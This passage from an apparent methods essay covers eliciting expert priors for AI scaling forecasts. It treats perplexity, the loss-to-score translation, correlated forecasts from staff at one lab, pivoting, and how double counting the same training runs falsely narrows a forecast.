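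An index lets an analyst compare forecasts about different benchmarks and notice when they conflict. Asking experts to forecast the index directly works poorly, because few of them know what 0.55 units means. Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in jumps the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but admit that such intuitions are vague. A single number also can't show that a model is better at some kinds of task than others. Claude models, for example, did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. It would make sense to ask experts about familiar benchmarks and use the index only to translate their forecasts into curve parameters.

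### Asking about perplexity instead

Forecasting the loss avoids the step from loss to score. Only lab staff could have done this for frontier models until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's perplexity figures since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a forecast of either can be converted into the other. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own unpublished code. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems.

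Losses can surprise forecasters too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall of 0.10 would take four and a half years at the first rate and less than eight months at the second. A forecast that extended the old trend would have been badly wrong, and asking forecasters for losses by date would not have revealed whether more compute or a better method caused the change.

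On 4 December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it misses the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. The post compares losses with Anthropic's internal capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

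| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. A line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would put o3's index at about 128, which is 21 points too low. Reinforcement learning shifts the second curve in the chain from compute to score, but not the first.

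Perplexity forecasts are therefore a good basis for a prior on the exponent and the loss floor, but a poor one for benchmark scores. The question should specify the text on which perplexity is measured, since each lab uses its own code and, as oaoage notes, only the slopes of the labs' curves are comparable. A floor estimated from OpenAI's code cannot be combined with the Chinchilla floor of 1.82 for ordinary text. Staff who also want to forecast scores could answer a second question about how much reinforcement learning would improve a given base model's scores.

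### The nearest precedent

In May 2023 Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, an interactive model that estimates when AI will transform the economy. It extrapolates scaling laws to estimate how much compute such an AI would need, then combines this with assumptions about spending and algorithmic progress to estimate when that much will be available. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, replaced some of these assumptions with forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament:

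| | Epoch AI's default | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, powers of ten a year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Growth in spending a year | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median year of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Part of this was predictive elicitation on a small scale. The tournament had asked how much more efficiently developers could train an image classifier by 2024 and by 2030. From the answers, the analysts worked out a yearly rate, which determined how quickly the world would move along the curve. But nobody had forecast the compute requirement, so the curve itself, which was based on scaling laws, still used Epoch AI's own assumptions.

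The conversion probably also made the ranges for the rates too narrow. The analysts joined the 5th percentile for the first year to the 5th percentile for the last, and likewise the 95th percentiles. This is correct only if a forecaster who is too low about one year is always too low about the other by a matching amount. Suppose a 90% range spans one power of ten in 2024 and 1.5 in 2030. Joining the ends gives a growth-rate range 0.08 powers of ten a year wide, whereas independent errors would give 0.30. The tournament's answers do not include the correlation between the errors for the two years, which Kadane's team used hypothetical results to estimate.

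The forecasters would probably have rejected the model's conclusions. With their inputs, it gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 for superforecasters and 65% for experts, but when asked directly, superforecasters gave 3.75% and experts 16%. An analyst could instead have searched for compute requirements high enough to produce those direct answers. That still would not have determined the curve, because the question defined transformative AI by world economic growth of more than 15% in a year. The same superforecasters gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, so some of their doubt was about the economy rather than compute.

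## Many staff from one lab: why their agreement counts for less

Lab staff are well placed to answer conditional questions, but colleagues who have seen the same internal results can all be wrong in the same way. A panel from one lab will probably agree closely, which makes its forecast look precise, and the analyst can't tell from that agreement whether the panelists share an error.

### Ten researchers and one curve

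Suppose a lab's last two models, trained with 10^24 and 10^25 operations, scored 20% and 40% on a benchmark. The lab has fitted a logistic curve with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, which gives 64% for the next model, at 10^26 operations. An analyst asks ten of the lab's researchers what that model will score. Each looks up the curve and adjusts its forecast slightly. Their answers average 64%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points.

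Researcher i's error is c + dᵢ, where c is the error that all ten take from the curve and dᵢ comes from that researcher's own adjustment. If one researcher's error has variance s², and the errors of any two researchers have correlation r, then c has variance r·s² and dᵢ has variance (1 − r)·s². Averaging n answers divides the variance of the individual parts by n but leaves c untouched:

Var(average) = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/n = s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

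With s = 10 points, r = 0.8 and n = 10, the variance of the panel's average is 82 and its standard deviation is 9.1 points, compared with 10 for one researcher alone. The average of n independent experts would have a variance of s²/n, so the panel is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts, which is 10/8.2, or about 1.2.

The analyst cannot see c. The answers differ only because of the individual parts, whose standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5. An analyst who treats the ten answers as independent divides 4.5 by √10 and reports a 90% interval of 62% to 66%. The correct interval is about 49% to 79%.

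*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) shows how to combine experts' forecasts when their errors are normally distributed and correlated, and finds the combined distribution "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence". *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. As the panel grows, that number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between the experts' errors, so a panel with a correlation of 0.8 can't provide more information than 1.25 independent experts.

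| Correlation | Worth of 10 experts | Worth of 100 experts | Standard deviation of the average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 3.2 points |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 9.1 |

A panel's error is most sensitive to the correlation between its members when that correlation is low. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.1 increases the error of a ten-person panel by 38%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the error by only 5%. So an analyst with a one-lab panel doesn't need to know the correlation exactly, but one with a large, varied panel has more to lose by assuming independence. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-member committee with a correlation of 0.1, which does no better than about ten independent voters. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, describe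 what one more correlated expert adds as "usually very little".

### Is 0.8 realistic?

Nobody seems to have published the correlation between forecasters at one AI lab, so 0.8 is an assumption, though not an extreme one by the standards of other fields. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 from medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 from economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 from sports forecasting. It also describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine received the same five facts and forecast its annual page sales. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which would make the thirteen worth 1.6 independent experts.

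The *Time* figure is the correlation between forecasts, but the formula uses the correlation between their errors. That could be lower, because forecasts also move together when everybody is right.

Broomell and Budescu model each opinion as a weighted average of pieces of evidence plus random noise. If all the experts see the same evidence and weight it in the same way, the correlation between their opinions is

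1/(1 + δ)

where δ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the noise-free opinion. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a δ of 0.25. The number of pieces of evidence drops out of the formula, so showing the ten researchers more internal charts would not make them more independent. They would have to look at different charts or disagree about which ones matter.

### The translation step returns the lab's own curve

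Suppose the analyst wants parameters as well as a forecast, and asks the same researchers about a model trained with 10^27 operations. The lab's curve gives 83%. From 64% and 83%, the translation step calculates a slope of 0.98 per tenfold increase in compute and a midpoint of 10^25.4 operations. These are the values the lab fitted in the first place, and one researcher could have copied them from a file. (If the analyst then updates this prior on the lab's two earlier scores, those scores count twice.)

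The translation also preserves any mistake in the curve's form. Suppose a fifth of the benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, so that the real ceiling is 80%. A curve with that ceiling fits the lab's two models just as well:

| Training compute | Lab's curve, ceiling 100% | Curve with ceiling 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 20% | 20% |
| 10^25 | 40% | 40% |
| 10^26 | 64% | 60% |
| 10^27 | 83% | 72% |

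Researchers who start from the lab's curve have no reason to answer 72%. They agree on 83% only because of an assumption that someone at the lab made when fitting the curve, perhaps without thinking about it, so their agreement is weak evidence for a high ceiling.

Small differences in how people report the same curve look like uncertainty about its parameters. If one researcher remembers the two values as 65% and 80%, and another as 60% and 85%, their answers imply slopes of 0.77 and 1.33. An analyst who fits a prior to ten such pairs will conclude that the panel is unsure how steeply scores rise with compute, when its members are all rounding the same curve differently. The resulting prior has a meaningless spread for the slope and none for the ceiling, which is the parameter that is really uncertain.

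Asking about more benchmarks doesn't help if the lab's error affects all of them. Suppose the horizontal axis is effective compute, and the lab believes its new algorithms are worth twice as much as they really are. All its forecasts would then be too high. The true score on the first benchmark would be about 57% instead of the forecast 64%, and on a benchmark with a slope of 2 and the same forecast, it would be 49%.

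As with the four AI results in the 2022 tournament, treating the benchmarks as independent makes a shared miss look far too unlikely. If each of five forecasts is equally likely to be too high or too low, all five will be too high one time in 32 with independent errors, but one time in six with normal errors and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. The analyst can represent the dependence by adding one shared error, u, to log compute in every curve. With a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, benchmark j has

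Sⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−kⱼ(log₁₀C + u − mⱼ)))

The slopes and midpoints differ between benchmarks, but u is the same for all of them and has a single prior. To find the spread of that prior, the analyst can give the researchers a hypothetical bad result on one benchmark and ask how they would revise their forecasts for the others, much as Kadane's team did with settings of the inputs.

### What insiders know that others don't

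Even a panel worth 1.2 experts would be valuable if each member knew far more than anyone outside. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to estimate this advantage in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). Shlegeris's median guess was that joining a frontier AI company is as useful as owning a crystal ball that shows what outsiders will know 2.5 months from now. The company staff Shlegeris asked gave similar answers, but nobody has done a proper survey.

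If AI time horizons double every seven months, 2.5 months of foresight corresponds to a 28% longer horizon. That would have been a modest advantage on the forecasts described earlier, several of which missed by much more. But the 2.5-month figure is a guess about information that helps make AI safe, and how companies train and use their models matters more for that than benchmark scores do. It also applies to a well-connected researcher who already hears a good deal from friends at the labs. Insiders could easily have a larger advantage over a typical forecaster, or on a question about their own lab's next model.

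The advantage has varied a lot over time. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Companies now tend to release models soon after testing them, so Shlegeris thinks staff no longer learn about capabilities much earlier than everyone else. The advantage could grow again if one company pulls ahead and faces less pressure to release.

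Most of an employee's private information is about their own company, and companies restrict some of it internally. Shlegeris estimates that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. Colleagues can therefore know different things, which is good for a panel. Someone who works on pretraining and someone who runs evaluations may share less evidence than two people on the same team.

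According to Shlegeris, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. An outside panel at the time would have been wrong about how to divide compute between model size and data, and staff at any of the three labs could have corrected it. But rival labs can also have the same private knowledge, so choosing one expert from each doesn't guarantee that their forecasts will be independent.

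ChatGPT's reception surprised the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was better than most staff at American labs expected.

### Do company staff forecast differently?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares forecasts by AI company employees with those of other groups. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They sampled company staff from as many of the chosen organisations as possible. In most of their analyses, they combine the company staff with the policy researchers as "AI experts". Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast economic growth overall and under each scenario.

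| Group | Probability of slow progress, middle half of answers | Probability of rapid progress, middle half of answers | Median growth forecast for 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 17% to 60% | 7% to 20% | 2.5% a year | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 17% to 60% | 5% to 20% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 30% to 66% | 5% to 15% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 20% to 60% | 5% to 25% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

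The AI experts expected faster growth than the other groups did if progress is rapid, but they thought rapid progress was about as likely as the economists did. Karger and colleagues found that differences between groups were small compared with disagreement within them. An analyst who recruited only AI experts would therefore still hear a wide range of opinions about the pace of AI.

However, this is weak evidence about the ten colleagues. The company staff came from many organisations, and the questions were too broad for any internal chart to answer. Grouping them with policy researchers could also hide a difference between the two groups. Most importantly, disagreement shows only the part of each person's error that the others don't share. The AI experts could disagree by 40 points and still share a large error, which nobody can measure until 2030.

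### Recruiting elsewhere

The simplest remedy is to ask fewer people at each lab and include more labs. For illustration, assume a correlation of 0.8 between colleagues and 0.3 between experts at different labs, who read the same papers and use similar methods. If everyone is equally accurate, the panels compare as follows:

| Panel | Worth in independent experts |
|---|---|
| Ten people from one lab | 1.2 |
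| Five from each of two labs | 1.8 |
| Two from each of five labs | 2.4 |
| One from each of five labs | 2.3 |
| One from each of ten labs | 2.7 |

Forecasts from five people at five different labs provide nearly twice as much evidence as forecasts from ten people at one lab. Adding a second person from each of the five labs provides little more.

People outside the lab will usually predict its next model's results less accurately, but they may still be worth asking. Suppose an outsider's error has a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 10 for each researcher at the lab, and a correlation of 0.3 with their errors. Giving the outsider 30% of the weight reduces the standard deviation of the panel's error from 9.1 to 8.3 points. Adding ninety more researchers from the lab would reduce it only to 9.0. Broomell and Budescu attribute the general point to Robin Hogarth, who showed in 1978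 that adding experts who lower the panel's average correlation is better than simply adding those with the best individual records.

Outsiders also share sources, and AI systems are becoming a common one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that many forecasters now privately consult the same AI system, so an analyst could recruit ten strangers and receive ten versions of one chatbot's answer. Using different chatbots may not solve the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which different language models made correlated errors, with higher correlations among more capable models. The analyst should at least ask panellists whether they used a chatbot.

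### Private knowledge and the simple average

Satopää (2017) shows in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* that, when forecasters use their information accurately, a simple average gives shared information exactly the right weight and private information too little. This differs from the common criticism that averages count shared information too many times.

Suppose the ten researchers all know about the internal curve, and one of them also knows about a new training method that should add 5 points to the score. That researcher answers 69%, the others answer 64%, and the average is 64.5%. An analyst who had all the information would say 69%. The average gives the shared curve full weight, but gives the private knowledge only a tenth of the weight it should have.

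Reweighting the answers barely helps. Satopää shows for two forecasters that the best fixed weights add up to more than one, which puts the result further from an uninformed baseline than the average. Extending the calculation to ten forecasters whose answers have a correlation of 0.8 gives each a weight of 0.122 instead of 0.1. The combined forecast of the gain from the new training method would then be 0.6 points instead of 0.5. The weights cannot be much higher, because every increase also exaggerates the effect of the shared curve.

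Satopää's argument is consistent with the earlier warning about counting one curve ten times, because the two concern different steps. The average puts the centre of the forecast in a reasonable place as far as the curve is concerned. The analyst overcounts the curve when dividing the variance by ten to calculate how certain to be.

Averages work well when forecasters share nearly all their information. Satopää gives the example of 787 visitors to a country fair in 1906 who guessed the weight of an ox. They had all looked at the same animal, and their average was within a pound of the truth. People forecasting political and economic events know different things, and researchers made their average probability more accurate by moving it away from 50%. A panel from one lab is closer to the visitors at the fair, except when someone on it knows something the others don't.

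### Asking for reasons and sources

The direct way to find out what one person knows is to ask. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why this works, treating a forecaster's belief as the sum of separate pieces of evidence, some of which other forecasters also have. A number reveals only the sum, but anyone who hears an explanation learns the pieces and can ignore those already counted and add the new ones. The paper proves that forecasters who report in turn combine their information faster, and end up with more of it, if they explain themselves than if they report only numbers.

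Explaining takes effort, so they also designed a payment scheme. A supervisor updates a forecast after each report, and each expert's payment depends on how much their report improved it. The supervisor commits to ignoring any report without an explanation. Reporting and explaining beliefs honestly is then an equilibrium, meaning that no expert can expect to gain by doing otherwise if the others are honest.

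These are theoretical results, and they assume that an explanation reveals exactly which evidence a person used. Lab staff may not be allowed to explain their forecasts. A researcher can perhaps say "72%" without breaking a confidentiality agreement, but not "72%, because the new optimizer halved our loss gap". A workable compromise would be a checklist on which each researcher could mark whether the forecast relies on the internal curve, small runs with the new method, early tests of the model itself, or published work, without giving any results. If nine out of ten mark only the internal curve, the analyst can count them as one source and spend the remaining time with the tenth.

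Colleagues also share incentives. Those who hold equity in their lab may prefer optimistic forecasts, and a lab that fears regulation may prefer its staff to give low forecasts for dangerous capabilities. These pressures add to the common error c, so averaging the forecasts won't remove their effect. Keeping answers confidential from the employer should help.

### Asking what colleagues will say

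Researchers who can't reveal their evidence may still be able to predict their colleagues' answers. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, use these predictions to separate shared from private information, a method they call pivoting.

Let q be the estimate implied by the shared evidence and tᵢ the estimate implied by researcher i's private evidence. The researcher's own forecast combines them, with weight w on the private part:

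fᵢ = (1 − w)·q + w·tᵢ

The researcher knows that colleagues have seen q but not what else they have seen. The best guess for their private estimates is the researcher's own forecast, so the expected average of the others is

gᵢ = (1 − w)·q + w·fᵢ

Averaging both equations over the panel and subtracting one from the other gives

t̄ = f̄ + (f̄ − ḡ)/w

where the bars denote averages. If the panel's own forecasts are higher than what its members expect from each other, the private evidence must point higher still.

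The analyst doesn't know w, but it cannot exceed 1. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" sets it to 1, which gives the smallest correction, f̄ + (f̄ − ḡ). Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes a stronger one, 3f̄ − 2ḡ, equivalent to setting w to ½.

For the ten researchers, a correlation of 0.8 implies a w of 0.2 if the individual parts of their errors come from private evidence and each person weights the evidence correctly. With the curve at 64%, someone whose own forecast is 69% would expect colleagues to average 65%. Suppose the panel's forecasts average 66% and its expectations of others average 64.4%. The minimal pivot gives 67.6% and Rilling's version 69.2%. On these assumptions, the typical errors would be:

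| Method | Standard deviation of the error | Worth in independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 9.1 points | 1.2 |
| Minimal pivot | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Rilling's pivot | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Ideal use of all the evidence | 6.0 | 2.8 |

That is a large improvement for one extra question per person. The improvement disappears if the researchers differ only because they rounded the curve differently. Each would then expect colleagues to give the same answer, so f̄ and ḡ would be equal and the correction would be zero, however wrong the curve was.

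Tests with people have been encouraging. Palley's dissertation, *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, reports three experiments, one in a controlled setting and two on real-world questions, and concludes that minimal pivoting can significantly outperform the simple average. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) more cautiously describes Palley and Soll's four studies as showing potential benefits, and notes that the method depends on its assumptions about what forecasters believe. Staff at one lab may satisfy those assumptions better than most crowds, because they know which charts their colleagues have seen.

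### Building the correlation into the pool

An analyst who can't reduce the correlation between researchers' errors can still allow for it. Forecasts on one question are usually enough for a rough estimate, as long as the researchers give intervals as well as medians. Suppose each gives an 80% interval of about 13 points either side of the median, which implies a standard deviation of 10 and a variance of 100, but the variance between the researchers' medians is only 20. If the intervals are well calibrated, the remaining 80 must come from error that the researchers share, so the correlation, r, is 0.8.

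Overconfidence makes this estimate of r too low. If the intervals were half as wide, the implied variance would be 25 and r would appear to be 0.2. The panel would then look like 3.6 independent experts, each with half the real error, and the analyst would give its average a standard deviation of 2.6 points instead of 9.1. An analyst who doubts the intervals can estimate r from past forecasts, or assume a high value for any panel from one lab.

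Estimating a separate correlation for each pair of experts is rarely practical. Ten people form 45 pairs, and Kahn (2012) warns in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* that weights calculated from such estimates are unstable when experts are very similar. Kahn's model for interchangeable experts needs only one correlation. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and two calibrated experts put it at 70% and 80%. The combined probability is 90% if their errors are independent, but only 76% if their errors have a correlation of 0.95.

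In Kahn's simulations with up to ten experts, a method that assumed independence did worse as the correlation and the number of experts increased. Simple averaging was clearly worse than the full model at low correlations but matched it at a correlation of 0.5. So for a panel from one lab, the choice of average matters less than the width of the distribution around it.

Averaging whole distributions with equal weights, as recommended earlier for small sets of seed questions, also suits such a panel, and it doesn't require the analyst to estimate r. If each researcher's distribution has a standard deviation of 10 and their medians have a standard deviation of 4.5, the averaged distribution has a standard deviation of 11, slightly wider than the correct 9.1. Multiplying the distributions, as the independence assumption would justify, gives a standard deviation of 3.2.

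None of these adjustments corrects the form of the curve. A wider distribution for the score at 10^26 operations makes the slope and midpoint less certain, but the prior still has a ceiling of 100% unless the analyst asks about the ceiling separately.

### Discussion, after private answers

If the experts discuss their forecasts, someone might mention the benchmark's ceiling. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a protocol by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, experts review the evidence together and write down their judgements privately. A facilitator then shows the group the individual distributions and leads a discussion of why they differ. Finally, the group agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion, so the analyst doesn't need a formula to combine several.

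The private answers should come first. Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, ran experiments on Estimize, a website that collects forecasts of company earnings, and restricted what some users could see. Independent forecasts gave a more accurate consensus, and the site began hiding other users' forecasts in November 2015.

Informal conversation can reduce a panel's accuracy more than an organised meeting. Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, studied what happens when experts talk to some of their colleagues and then report to someone who doesn't know who talked to whom. The loss of accuracy is smallest when everyone talks to the same number of people. Among sparse networks, it is largest in a star, where everyone talks to one central person. Suppose nine of the ten researchers each average their own view with that of the colleague who maintains the scaling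 curve, and that colleague averages all ten views. The central colleague's original view then has 46% of the weight in the panel's average, and each of the others has 6%. Even if the original views were independent, the panel would be worth 4.1 experts instead of 10.

A facilitated discussion can reveal this structure because people have to say where their numbers came from. It also lets the one researcher who knows about the new training method try to convince the rest. But if all ten trust the curve, the facilitator will find little disagreement to explore, and the group may leave more confident than it arrived. Including someone from outside the lab would help, especially someone without access to the curve who will ask why its ceiling is 100%. Afterwards, the analyst should treat the agreed distribution as one expert's opinion, however many people took part.

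## When the experts have already seen the data

A prior should describe what people know apart from the data. But lab staff form their views about scaling largely by watching the lab's own training runs, which are often the runs the analyst is about to fit. In that case, their answers share information with the data and with each other, and an analyst who treats them as an ordinary prior counts the runs twice. The same can happen when the prior comes from a language model that has read the published estimates.

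### How double counting narrows a forecast

Suppose a lab's runs give an exponent of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.020. The loss floor is 1.80, and the largest run has a loss of 2.30. The analyst asks a researcher to forecast the loss of a run with 1,000 times as much compute. The researcher knows nothing relevant beyond the lab's runs, so they extend the curve and give a median loss of 2.05, with a 90% range of 2.00 to 2.11. The translation step converts this into an exponent of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.020, which is the lab's original fit. The forecast looks like new information because it is about a run that nobody has done.

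If D stands for the runs and K for whatever else the researcher knows, the researcher's belief is

p(θ|D,K) ∝ p(D|θ)·p(θ|K)

Multiplying by the likelihood again gives p(D|θ)²·p(θ|K). For a normal distribution, squaring the likelihood halves the variance, so the standard deviation falls from 0.020 to 0.014. Treating ten such answers as independent counts the likelihood eleven times and reduces the standard deviation to 0.020/√11, or 0.006.

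| Evidence the analyst counts | Standard deviation of the exponent | Stated 90% range for the loss at 1,000 times the compute | Actual chance that the range is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runs | 0.020 | 2.00 to 2.11 | 90% |
| The runs and one answer | 0.014 | 2.01 to 2.09 | 76% |
| The runs and ten answers | 0.006 | 2.03 to 2.07 | 38% |

The median is 2.05 in every row, so nothing about the forecast looks odd. But the redundant answers make the compute budget look more certain than it is. Based on the runs alone, the lab needs between 1,000 and 850,000 times its largest run's compute to reach a loss of 2.00. Adding ten redundant answers narrows that range to between 4,200 and 26,000 times, even though they contain no new information.

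False certainty also makes the analyst update too little on new data. If a later set of runs gives an estimated exponent of 0.07 with a standard error of 0.03, an analyst who started from the honest distribution moves to 0.091, while one who started from the narrowest distribution moves only to 0.099.

Statisticians have objected that "using the data twice" is "a rather vague concept" (*Inherent Difficulties of Non-Bayesian Likelihood-based Inference*, 2010), but it has an exact meaning in this example, because the analyst gets the same posterior as if the data file listed every run twice. *Elicitation of Weibull priors* (2010) treats an ideal expert's opinion as equivalent to an independent sample of data. The researcher's opinion here is instead equivalent to a copy of the sample the analyst already has.

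*On econometric inference and multiple use of the same data* (2015) shows formally that using the same data a second time gives no Bayesian justification for a new posterior, but it also describes reuse as "inescapable" in fields that cannot run experiments. Frontier AI is close to being such a field, since few developers can afford to repeat their largest training runs.

### Doctors who had seen the trial

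Health economists often face the same problem. Trials of new treatments usually end long before long-term survival is known, so analysts ask doctors to forecast it, as *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* describes. *Extrapolating Survival from Randomized Trials Using External Data* explains how to turn such a forecast into a prior for the simplest survival curve, which has a constant death rate. A belief that 20% of patients will survive five years implies a rate of −ln(0.2)/5, or 0.32 a year. The analyst then combines this prior with the trial's data, which is correct only if the belief came from somewhere other than the trial.

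In *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival* (2019), Cope, Ayers and colleagues interviewed seven specialists about a new leukaemia treatment for children and young adults. Six came from the network of doctors running the treatment's clinical trial. Each specialist looked at the trial's survival curve for the first 18 months, then estimated survival at two, three, four and five years. The team converted these estimates into death rates and added them to the same 18 months of trial data. It also used the trial's survival figure at 18 months to calculate the first rate.

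The forecasts became much more precise. Some of the added precision was justified, because the doctors also knew how patients had fared on older treatments, but we can't tell from the analysis how much. Cope and colleagues suspected that the flat end of the curve had influenced the doctors too strongly.

Later results don't settle the question. The combined model put two-year survival at 67.5%, and the trial later reported 66%, although six of the seven doctors had guessed too low. But two years was only six months beyond the data the doctors had seen. Double counting would do the most harm at five years, where the model put survival at 54.9%, with a 95% range of 24.5% to 80.5%.

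Cope and colleagues avoided the worst version of the error by fitting a separate curve for each doctor and then pooling the curves, so adding doctors did not make the forecast narrower. In the scaling example, the same approach would give a standard deviation of 0.014 however many researchers answered, which is still too low but much better than 0.006.

### The same runs, private runs and known scores

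The value of an expert's answer depends on what the expert has seen. If the experts have seen only the analyst's runs, their opinion of the exponent adds nothing, and the analyst should use the runs. The analyst would learn more by asking them about things the runs don't show, such as whether the small models were badly tuned or whether the next model will use a different recipe.

The strongest reason to ask staff is that they may have seen private runs. Suppose the analyst's runs again give an exponent of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.020, and the lab has other runs that give 0.12 with the same standard deviation. A researcher who has seen both sets and weights them correctly will believe 0.110 ± 0.014. If the analyst combines that belief with their own runs as though the two were independent, they get 0.107 ± 0.012. Someone with all the evidence would give the analyst's 90% range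 an 81% chance of containing the true exponent. The error is real but fairly small, and the estimate is closer to 0.110 than it would have been if the analyst had asked nobody.

Private evidence can include failures that a lab doesn't want to publicise. Buck Shlegeris thinks OpenAI staff knew well before outsiders that simply scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not produce massive gains. An outside analyst could not have learned this by fitting the public results available at the time.

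Staff may also know the answer already. Suppose the best public score on a benchmark is 40%, and an analyst asks what the best score will be by the end of December. A researcher knows that the lab's unreleased model has scored 71% and is due out in November, so they answer 71%, with an 80% interval of 70% to 72%. The researcher is reporting a test result and a release date, but the translation step treats the answer as a forecast from a scaling curve. If the analyst assumes that the new model used ten times as much compute as the old one, the slope is between 1.25 and 1.35 per tenfold increase, which looks extremely precise.

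The researcher may have no idea what the slope is. It would be 2.7 if the model used three times as much compute, and 0.88 if it used thirty times as much. These slopes imply scores of 97% and 86% after another tenfold increase in compute, but the analyst's prior allows only 89% to 90%. More reinforcement learning could also have raised the score without any change in pretraining compute.

The release date can distort the slope just as badly. If the researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that the release will slip into January, the 80% interval stays at about 70% to 72%. If the chance is 15%, the 10th percentile drops to 40%, which would still be the best public score if the release slipped. The translated slope then ranges from zero to 1.35, even though the researcher's view of scaling hasn't changed.

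The analyst should ask whether respondents already know a result that would probably settle the question. If they do and can share it, the analyst should add the score and the model's compute to the data. The same people can then forecast a run that nobody has tested. If they can't reveal the score, or even that one exists, the analyst should let them skip the question without giving a reason. An unusually narrow interval may also indicate that a respondent has seen the result.

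Staff can know more than outsiders for only a short time. According to Shlegeris, Anthropic published evaluation results for its Mythos model about a month after deploying it internally. A survey run during that month would still mix forecasts with known results.

### Asking for earlier beliefs

If staff are asked what they believed before they saw the runs, hindsight bias can distort their answers, because people who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it. Suppose a researcher once believed that the exponent was 0.13 ± 0.04, but now remembers believing it was 0.11 ± 0.03. Combining the runs with the original belief would give 0.106 ± 0.018, while combining them with the remembered belief would give 0.103 ± 0.017.

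So even a distorted memory does less damage here than a current opinion, which would give 0.014 or less. But the analyst can't check how distorted a memory is, and a researcher who joined the lab after the runs has no earlier belief to recall. Written records are better because nobody can unconsciously revise them. A budget request or planning document, for example, may contain a forecast with a date on it.

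### Keeping the answers and the data apart

The analyst could instead leave out the runs and use the experts' answers as the final distribution. This loses nothing if the experts have seen everything and combined it perfectly. In practice, it replaces calculation with informal judgement at the stage where calculation is most reliable. If the experts' view comes from a faulty fit, like the one in the original Chinchilla paper, the analyst has no likelihood to correct it with. The analyst also can't check how a different formula would change the result.

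A less drastic option is to record the experts' answers on a fixed date and fit only to runs completed later. If the prior is 0.10 ± 0.020 and the later runs have a standard error of 0.030, the combined standard deviation is 0.017, and every run counts once. The analyst has to wait for new runs, which may be few and expensive. Staff will also see the new results as they arrive, so the analyst can't ask them for a revised prior.

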